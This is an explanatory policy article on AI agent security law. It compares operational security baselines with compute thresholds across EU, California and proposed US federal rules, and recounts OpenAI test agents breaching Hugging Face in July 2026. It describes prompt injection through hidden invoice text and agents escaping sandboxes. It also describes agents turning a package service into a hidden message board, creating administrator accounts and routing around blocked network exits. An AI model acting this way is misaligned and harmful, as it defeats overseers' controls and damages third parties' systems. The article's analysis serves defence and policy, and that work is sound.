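# Mandatory operational security rules for AI agents as an alternative to capability thresholds

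## Two ways to write an AI safety rule

Operational security rules for AI agents are legal requirements on how an organisation runs AI software that can act on its own. They cover which systems the software can reach, what it may change there and what record it leaves. A law that imposes them sets an operational security baseline, a minimum set of security practices that every covered organisation must follow, however capable its AI is. Most AI safety laws, including those of the European Union and California, instead impose their strictest duties only once a model, or the company behind it, passes a threshold of computing power, revenue or measured ability. The choice between the two designs became an active political issue in 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models.

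### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools and gives it credentials so that it can act. An agent usually consists of a model, external tools, data sources, memory, a planning process and the permissions it needs to act, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

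A firm of forty people might set up an agent to handle its invoices. The agent's model runs on the servers of the company that trained it. Its tools are small programs that open attachments, look up purchase orders, create payments and send emails. Its credentials are digital keys to the firm's mailbox and accounting system, and a network connection links these parts. When an invoice arrives, the model reads it and finds the matching order, and the agent enters a payment and emails the supplier a payment date without anyone in the office handling the invoice.

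The company that trained the model is the developer, and the invoice firm is the deployer, the party that runs the model for some purpose. EPIC's *AI Legislation Scorecard* (2024), a guide to AI bills from a US privacy group, points out that one organisation can be both. A developer is both when it tests its own agent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses "deployer" only for organisations that serve AI to end users. A baseline needs the wider sense, because the invoice firm controls access to the mailbox even though it doesn't serve AI to anyone.

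Now suppose a fraudster sends an invoice with a line of white text on the white page, instructing the agent to replace a supplier's bank details and forward the past year's mail to an outside address. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The agent could do the same damage without a fraudster if the model misunderstood its task. Ordinary security controls are appealing in large part because they work the same way in both cases, so nobody has to know why the agent misbehaved.

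### Four controls and what gets past them

Least privilege means giving a user, program or agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) divides an agent's permissions by resource (one mailbox, not all of them), by data (invoices, not personnel files) and by operation (read, write, export, administer). It also recommends access that expires, and an extra approval before any deletion, export or change of privileges. Under these limits, the invoice agent can read bank details but not edit them, and can draft a payment but not release it. The hidden instruction to change the account number then fails even if the model tries to follow it.

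The remaining risk is misuse of the permissions the job requires. The agent has to draft payments, so it can draft one for a forged invoice, and a tired clerk may release it. It also has to act on documents that strangers send, which lets an outsider with no permissions steer a trusted agent that has them. In security, this is called the "confused deputy" problem.

Egress control restricts which outside systems a computer or agent can reach, usually by blocking everything not on an approved list. The invoice agent needs the mail server, the accounting system and the model provider. If the firm blocks the rest of the internet, the agent cannot upload the mail archive to the fraudster's site or download a malicious program. But an agent that may email any address can still paste the archive into a message, which the network filter will pass as normal traffic, so the firm would have to restrict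 recipients too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that an agent may gain access beyond its intended privileges if an approved list is incomplete or out of date, and that a compromised agent could use its tools to smuggle data out. They want a human check before anything leaves the network in cases where an error would have serious consequences.

A log lets the firm find out what an agent did, but only after the fact, and only if somebody reads it and it is tamper-resistant, meaning the agent could not rewrite it. The five-country guide gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The remedy is to run agents where they have no write access to logs, and to hold every request to delete a record until a person has reviewed it.

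Even an intact log can be misleading. In another of the guide's scenarios, close to the invoice firm's situation, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. Every log entry shows a trusted agent doing its usual work, and the attack is detected late. The records are also long and repetitive, and agents can act faster than people can watch.

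That procurement agent had broad access because the organisation examined its permissions only once, at deployment. An access review repeats that examination on a schedule and removes permissions that are no longer justified. Suppose the invoice agent received access to payroll in December for the year-end accounts. Without reviews, it probably still has that access in June, because nobody was responsible for removing it. A quarterly review would catch this, but the agent would keep the unneeded access until then, and the review would not remove a permission that is justified but dangerous.

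These controls overlap deliberately, an approach called defence in depth. It uses several independent safeguards for the same purpose so that one failure does not defeat them all. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists it with least privilege among the core principles of security. The white-text attack has to get past the permissions and then the network list, and it leaves a trace whether or not it succeeds. A convincing forged invoice sent from a supplier's hacked account gets past all four controls, though good bookkeeping might catch it.

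The central argument for a baseline is that nothing in this list depends on how capable the model is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners come close to making this argument when they write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. A weak model with access to the payment system can do more damage than a highly capable one that can only draft letters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, applies the argument to the events of 2026. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that longstanding practices such as monitoring and stronger sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment) could have mitigated or prevented the Hugging Face breach. Two months later, McKinney and Python (2026) extended the claim in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* to that year's other breaches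 by AI systems under test.

The agencies are more cautious than EFF. They too want organisations to treat agent security as part of ordinary cyber security, but they warn that controls designed for human staff do not always work for agents, and that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal. For now they would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which suggests they do not think the known controls are enough.

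### Duties that begin at a threshold

The opposite design is a capability trigger, which imposes duties when a model can do, or is presumed able to do, something dangerous, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Evaluating the model can establish whether it has such a capability, and AI developers already do this under voluntary policies. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds capability thresholds among their shared components. These are levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

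Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that using evaluations as a legal trigger would reward developers for not testing, since a company that never runs the test never learns that it has crossed the line. They add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that such properties tend to emerge during training, when they are hardest to pin down. If a law applies only after these questions are settled, it cannot help anyone settle them.

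Legislators mostly use a proxy threshold, a measurable stand-in for capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names computing power, revenue and spending as the common ones. The best known is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, and the threshold is usually 10^25 or 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists its merits: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. A compute threshold also exempts nearly all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts it as an advantage that only a few companies can carry out training runs of that size, and only once or twice a year.

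Training compute no longer tracks danger closely. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It could beat many larger models at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Models of this type improve when they have more time to reason before answering, but a training threshold does not count that computing because it happens at inference, when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds do not address inference. It also lists four ways that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified to build a frontier-grade model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing ones, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

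Even counting training compute is less straightforward than it looks. A training run that crashed and restarted might count once or twice, and the computing that produced artificial training data might not count at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have many possible answers, and two states could easily choose different ones.

Another defect seems more serious for agents. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes, training compute does not account for how people distribute and use a model, so it is the same whatever permissions the invoice agent has. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor proxy for risk, while statistics on actual use may track risk well but are hard to collect.

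Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to the company instead. Their sample clause covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Companies change more slowly than models, and duties on a company can address risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as sabotage by an employee. The California report, however, calls generic developer-level thresholds undesirable in the current landscape. It would use training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look, and *Beyond Training* takes a similar view. None of these triggers would cover the invoice firm, and their proponents don't intend them to.

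### Comparing a wide rule with a narrow one

How strict a rule is tells little about how much harm it averts. That depends on three shares multiplied together:

*harm averted = total harm × scope × compliance × prevention*

Scope is the share of all harm that comes from the organisations a rule covers, so a rule that binds five companies has wide scope if those five cause most of the harm. Compliance is the share of covered organisations that follow the rule. Prevention is the share of harm that the rule stops when an organisation follows it.

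Air-pollution planners in the United States have long calculated the effect of a rule in this way. The National Emissions Collaborative's *Instructions for Providing Control Measure Information for State-Specific Rules* multiplies the efficiency of a control device by the "effectiveness" of the rule and by its "penetration", the share of emissions from facilities subject to it. Under the federal definitions in the eCFR, the online edition of US regulations, a control counts only for the time that it operates as designed. By that standard, an approved network list does not count as compliance while it is switched off, even if the paperwork records it as in place. Public health uses a shorter formula, in which a programme's impact is its reach times its efficacy. NCCMT's *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives* traces this definition to Abrams and colleagues in 1996.

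Here is the sum for two imaginary rules. All the figures are invented. Total harm from everyday agent failures is 1,000 units a year.

| Invented rule | Scope | Compliance | Prevention | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule for frontier developers | 10% | 90% | 80% | 72 |
| Baseline for everyone who runs agents | 80% | 50% | 30% | 120 |

Half the covered organisations ignore the baseline, and at the rest it prevents less than a third of the harm. It still prevents considerably more harm than a capability threshold, because it applies where most of the harm occurs.

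The ranking reverses if we add a rare catastrophe that has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing 100,000 units of harm, always at a frontier developer. This adds an average of 1,000 units a year. Both rules cover the developer, so scope is 100% for each. With its other figures unchanged, the strict rule averts 720 of those units. The baseline averts 25 if it prevents only 5% of such events even where the developer follows it, on the theory that a model able to cause a catastrophe can also get around ordinary controls. The totals are now 792 units averted for the strict rule and 145 for the baseline.

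With these figures, the strict rule is better if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above roughly 1 in 1,450. If the rule would prevent only 10% of catastrophes instead of 80%, the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 135. Nobody can estimate these odds that precisely. A good part of the disagreement between supporters of the two designs is probably about how likely a catastrophe is and whether strict rules for frontier developers would stop the worst events.

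The formula treats organisations that break a rule as average, but the careless ones may well cause most of the harm. It also ignores that the shares affect one another, since a regulator can inspect five companies far more closely than fifty thousand. Finally, it leaves out cost, the greatest weakness of wide rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 2025 Texas bill on AI in consequential decisions that might have required a small business to complete an impact assessment merely to advertise a job on social media. A badly drafted security baseline could burden small businesses in the same way.

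### Replacement or floor

A legislature could enact baseline security rules instead of capability thresholds, or it could enact both, so that everyone who runs agents must meet a minimum standard and frontier developers must do more. EFF leans towards the first option, since Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues want any new legislation to concentrate on the immediate risks that the 2026 incidents demonstrated. The blueprint that OpenAI published on 21 October 2026 takes the second. It calls for transparency and accountability rules for frontier labs, and for governments to require developers, deployers, model-hosting services and even users to secure the systems they control.

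In the invented example, the strict rule and a baseline floor together avert about 908 units, compared with 792 for the strict rule alone and 145 for the baseline alone. This assumes that the two rules fail independently and that the baseline also applies to everything the strict rule covers. Most of the gain over the strict rule comes from preventing everyday failures at organisations that no threshold would reach. Independence is a generous assumption, because a developer that neglects its network controls may also neglect its capability tests.

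## Laws that begin at a threshold: the EU, California and the proposed FRONTIER Act

Two threshold laws already bound OpenAI when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act had applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) had been in effect since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would displace much of the three states' laws.

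All of them rely on training compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (a value that training adjusts) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 10^25 operations, which is the European threshold. A model ten times as large, trained on the same data, reaches the American threshold of 10^26.

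### The European presumption

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. These criteria are the closest the Act's trigger comes to a test of whether a model is an agent, and they affect only whether the stricter duties apply.

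Article 55 of the Act contains those duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. It must also maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the article doesn't define "adequate". The detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can use to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

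### California and the states that followed

SB 53 defines two levels of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" also has annual revenue above $500 million, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. In late January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. Yet Anthropic had published a compliance framework under the law a month earlier. Outsiders evidently cannot always tell who is above the compute threshold, because developers seldom publish their training compute.

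All frontier developers must publish a report on a new model before releasing it. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and send the state a risk summary every quarter. LawAI notes that the office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour after it receives a report.

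The definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths falls outside the definition, as does a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The definition also excludes an attack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large.

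New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold. Developers above it must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

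### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that it is a stand-alone piece of the much broader Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that earlier proposal as a discussion draft that also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards.

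The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The Act totals revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or begun to | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
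| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Registration; a public risk framework; a yearly audit; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

The federal bill's spending test covers companies that a revenue test misses. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on models and earns $30 million would count as large under the bill but not in California. The bill also counts a model's original training along with any later fine-tuning, which presumably fits the argument in *Beyond Training*. Read literally, this rule might make a small firm a frontier developer if it fine-tunes someone else's huge open-weight model (one that anyone can download and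 modify).

An outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. For very large developers, an "independent verification organisation" would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough. The standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a great deal to the assessor's judgment. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, receive their reports at the same time as the developer, and could order an extra assessment after an incident. Breaches of most duties would cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

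The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on that ground. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face ten years in prison.

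The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's, including the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but it adds help with cyber weapons. An emergency order is therefore unavailable for smaller dangers, however badly a company runs its tests.

The bill had not become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which tracks the bill, showed no action through early September after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. That month, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors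 must reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will hold both chambers, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*.

### Security duties aimed at the weights

These laws also contain security rules. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the company protects unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and tampering. The FRONTIER Act has a nearly identical requirement, and the AI Act's duty extends to the whole model and the infrastructure it runs on. These rules are justified because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the weights back.

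Protecting the weights keeps outsiders away from the model, but it doesn't stop the model's agents from breaking into someone else's systems, as they did in July. A company could store its weights securely and still give a test agent an open internet connection and a spare administrator's password. Neither the American texts nor Article 55 mentions approved network lists, expiring credentials or access reviews.

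Some provisions come closer to operational security rules. SB 53 frameworks must address catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Signatories to the European code of practice commit to putting sandboxes around models, partly to stop a model from copying out its own weights. These sandboxes would also hinder an agent trying to reach a third party, but the code is voluntary and the measure addresses a narrower danger than the one that materialised.

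The FRONTIER Act would give its new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, which could go beyond the topics listed in the bill. An emergency order could also be limited to cases where "specified safeguards or security measures" are absent. The Under Secretary might therefore require egress controls for agent tests without another vote in Congress, but could also choose not to. That uncertainty is one argument for writing containment rules into the bill itself.

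The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the lead Democratic sponsor, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state laws the bill aims to displace. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, for example by requiring the invoice firm to limit its agent's permissions. It is less clear whether they could regulate how developers contain their own tests. Such a rule might survive because it does not concern disclosure, audits or reporting. But if its purpose was to prevent a catastrophe, a state such as California could probably not send in an independent auditor to check compliance, which would make the rule hard to verify.

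### The case for starting with computing power

Thresholds appeal partly because they exempt nearly everyone. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that it focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). With so few companies covered, inspectors can read unredacted records and interview staff at each of them every six months.

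Thresholds also allow scrutiny before anyone gets hurt. The American definitions cover a company as soon as it begins a training run above the threshold, and the European notice can be due before the run ends. An operational security baseline also applies in advance, but it doesn't cover what a new model can do, so a law limited to network settings would not reveal that a model can help design a pathogen.

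Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest early defence of the approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They valued training compute for much the same reasons as the later California report did and, like that report, wanted to use it only as a first filter. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine which safeguards a developer must adopt.

Today's laws roughly follow that plan. In California, a large developer that crosses 10^26 operations must say which capabilities it considers dangerous, test for them and explain its response, but crossing the threshold does not in itself require a particular safeguard. The proxy threshold thus leads to capability triggers that companies mostly write themselves. Because the laws use compute as a filter, objections to compute as a measure of danger do not quite apply to them. The later requirements still depend on the filter catching the right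 models.

### Cheaper capability and missed evaluations

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that fixed thresholds overestimated anyone's ability to predict what a model of a given size can do. She gave the example of Falcon 180B, a large open-weight model from 2023 that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Meta had trained the smaller model on far more text, so by the six-operations rule it still took about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Compute is therefore a better guide than size, but a fivefold drop in one year still makes it difficult to set a fixed threshold in statute.

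*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in roughly 27 months. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take 10^25, well below the American threshold, but would be just as dangerous.

The cost of running a model has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. These prices show how quickly an ability that only a few large customers could once afford becomes affordable for everyone, including firms that no threshold covers. Because they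 are prices for using models, not for training them, they don't directly show how fast dangerous models fall below a training threshold.

Evaluations, the second stage of Heim and Koessler's plan, can miss what a model is able to do. A test shows only what the model did with particular prompts and tools. Someone with better tools may get more out of it later, so a poor result is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Testing also carries risk, and the July breach happened during it. A law that responds to danger by requiring more evaluation creates more occasions for capable agents to run in test environments that may not contain them. This is a reason to secure the tests rather than to stop testing, but the threshold laws contain little about how to do so.

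The usual reply is that regulators can update thresholds. The Commission can change the European figure to reflect better algorithms and hardware, and can designate individual models below it in the meantime. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes each year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, even though officials would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would justify lowering them.

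Even a regulator with full powers would have to lower the threshold about tenfold every two years to keep pace with the trend Ho and colleagues found, and each cut would bring in more companies. Duties designed for a few giant companies, such as yearly outside audits, would soon apply to mid-sized software firms. If the regulator left the threshold unchanged, the law would cover a shrinking share of the models that can do a given kind of damage. Nobody has found a way to keep the law tied to a fixed level of danger while also keeping the list of companies short. The best defence of thresholds is that a threshold that rises with the frontier will at least cover the newest models, whose abilities nobody yet understands.

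Ball and Ramakrishnan's company-based proposal, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, avoids some of these problems. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of their approach by basing its upper tiers on spending, but a company must first cross the compute threshold to enter any tier. A company that spent $3 billion a year but kept every training run just under 10^26 operations would have no obligations under the bill, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would cover it. Their approach also suits the failures of 2026 better, because a leaky test environment is a fault in how a company works and will still be there whichever model the company tests next.

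### Was the July breach reportable?

Both laws in force covered OpenAI. Whether it had to report the breach depends on how each law defines an incident. The two American definitions have the same four headings but differ in a few important words.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights | Only if it leads to injury or other listed harm | Always |
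| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The same |
| A model deceives its developer to get past controls | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke deception | The same |

The breach probably fell below the threshold in California's law. Loss of control counts only when it is "causing death or bodily injury", in the wording LawAI quotes, and a break-in at a website for sharing models does not normally injure anyone. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but this one was far too small to qualify.

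The deception heading is the most open to dispute. It applies to a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. An agent can leave a sandbox through a software flaw without deceiving anyone. If it did hide its actions, a test of hacking skill is probably not an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so the exception for such evaluations would not help the company. The behaviour would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the company makes that judgement first, so a company that did not want to disclose the incident would have had a respectable legal argument.

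The developer would have had a much weaker argument for not reporting the incident under the FRONTIER Act, since loss of control is reportable even when nobody gets hurt. A press release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan linked the incident to the bill at the time, calling an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". However, the bill doesn't define loss of control. A developer might argue that it never lost control of an agent it could switch off at any time, even if it didn't know what the agent was doing. The 72-hour report would also go to the Commerce Department in confidence. The bill doesn't require the developer to warn the company its agent broke into, which has the most urgent need to know.

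The EU's wording was the broadest in force in July. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar minimum. The code of practice has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, for which signatories are expected to submit an initial report within five days. A signatory whose agent had broken into another company would struggle to argue that this category did not apply.

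All these duties depend on somebody noticing when a company fails to report, and often only an insider can. SB 53 protects employees who disclose a violation, but LawAI points out that it doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies frequently hire for adversarial testing and safety evaluations. So the people running the tests that produced the 2026 incidents could be among the least protected. Under the federal bill, which is weaker still, an employee could report an incident and then lose their job. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, notes that the sponsors left out all the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft but kept a channel through which any member of the public can report an incident.

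### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The first real test of a threshold law against these incidents is under way in Brussels. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

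The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't cover such testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development work on a model before the developer puts it on the market, because legislators did not want to regulate every laboratory experiment. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which would seem to include an agent operating inside another company's live systems. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and no one intended these agents to get out of their test environment, so the exemption may still apply.

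More broadly, the Commission can point to its July 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and to the Act's preamble, under which developers should manage systemic risk throughout that life. The exemption is also of little use for a model that was already on sale at the time of the test. For an unreleased model, the lawyers' reading fits the exemption's wording better than the Commission's does, though a court might well give more weight to the Act's purpose.

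OpenAI could also dispute a fine for the July breach because of its timing, even if it lost on the exemption. Article 55 had applied for eleven months by then, but the power to fine began only in August. A failure to fix the test environment afterwards would be easier to punish. The lawyers' reading is odd, because it would require a developer to notify the Commission of a powerful model before finishing its training, but not to contain the model during the tests that follow.

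## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

The Hugging Face breach is a hard test for a security baseline because the agents behind it were skilled enough to find previously unknown software flaws. If ordinary controls would have stopped them, the same controls should stop most weaker agents. Nearly everything known about the controls comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026.

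The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that stop its products from being used for hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

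Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. The agents needed packages, the ready-made components that programmers install instead of writing their own. OpenAI therefore hosted a package service, JFrog Artifactory, which the agents shared and which could reach the internet to fetch packages.

### Two months of warnings

The first signs came during training. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the service to get onto the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but the leaders who handled the later incident did not know about the message board.

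Also on 26 May, more than six weeks before the July breach, OpenAI agents in an unrelated training workload used other people's credentials to create an unauthorised repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no connection between the two incidents.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. It continued for another week, until the agents' traffic knocked the service offline late on 4 July.

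Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found the administrator-level compromise. They took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service. The next day they reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board during this period and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI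 agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the figure of about 700.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began the investigation that traced the breach to its own agents only on 19 July, after an alert about odd activity inside its network. It told Hugging Face what it had found on 20 July and the public a day later.

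### Five controls and their condition

Five controls mattered most. The clauses in the last column illustrate what a baseline could require and do not come from any law.

| Control | State when the breach began | A clause that would have required better |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Individual logins absent until 5 July; access still weak afterwards | Each agent has its own login, which expires with the task, and shared services refuse anonymous requests |
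| Network exit | Present but weak, then defeated | The approved list binds every service an agent can reach, and a separate firewall enforces it |
| Isolation | Present and defeated around each agent; weak between agents | High-risk tests run behind two independent barriers and share no services |
| Alerts | Present but weak | Staff monitor high-risk tests around the clock, with alarms for unusual traffic and new administrators |
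| Authority to halt | Present but weak | A confirmed escape stops the run, which restarts only after a named person approves the fix |

OpenAI had deliberately set up a single login for the package service that many workloads shared. The login let agents write files as well as install packages, so they could build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. Least privilege would have ruled out this arrangement, because an agent that is only installing software doesn't need to write files that others can read. Individual logins would have made it easier to see what each agent was doing.

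OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. METR explains that creating it required only the minimal permissions for installing packages, because the software does not keep its users' activity separate. A least-privilege rule could therefore have restricted the agents little further. The remaining fault was letting agents that should have had no contact with each other share a service.

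Access reviews would have had to happen much more often than they usually do. Agents created their first two administrator accounts on 26 June, nine days before responders discovered the compromise, and on 20 July responders deleted 22 more accounts that agents had made. A quarterly review would almost certainly have missed all of these accounts. An automatic check on every new administrator account would have worked if somebody had acted on the results.

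### The package service as a way out

On 9 July, an agent that had already broken out of its sandbox tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent then went through the package service.

That service needed internet access to download packages, but agents could also make it contact unrelated sites. The first one they reached in July was a public bug-tracking page. Evidently no separate barrier limited the service to the addresses it needed. OpenAI blames zero-days, software flaws that can't be patched in advance because the software's maker doesn't know about them. But a firewall on a separate machine can still restrict a service after an attacker has taken it over.

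Such a firewall would probably have made the breach much harder, though not impossible. Researchers routinely download models and data from Hugging Face, so the site could easily have been on the approved list. The firewall would then have had to distinguish downloads from changes. The controls in May did not do this reliably, since agents created a repository through a web cache that OpenAI had provided for accessing internet content.

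### Isolation that depended on one service

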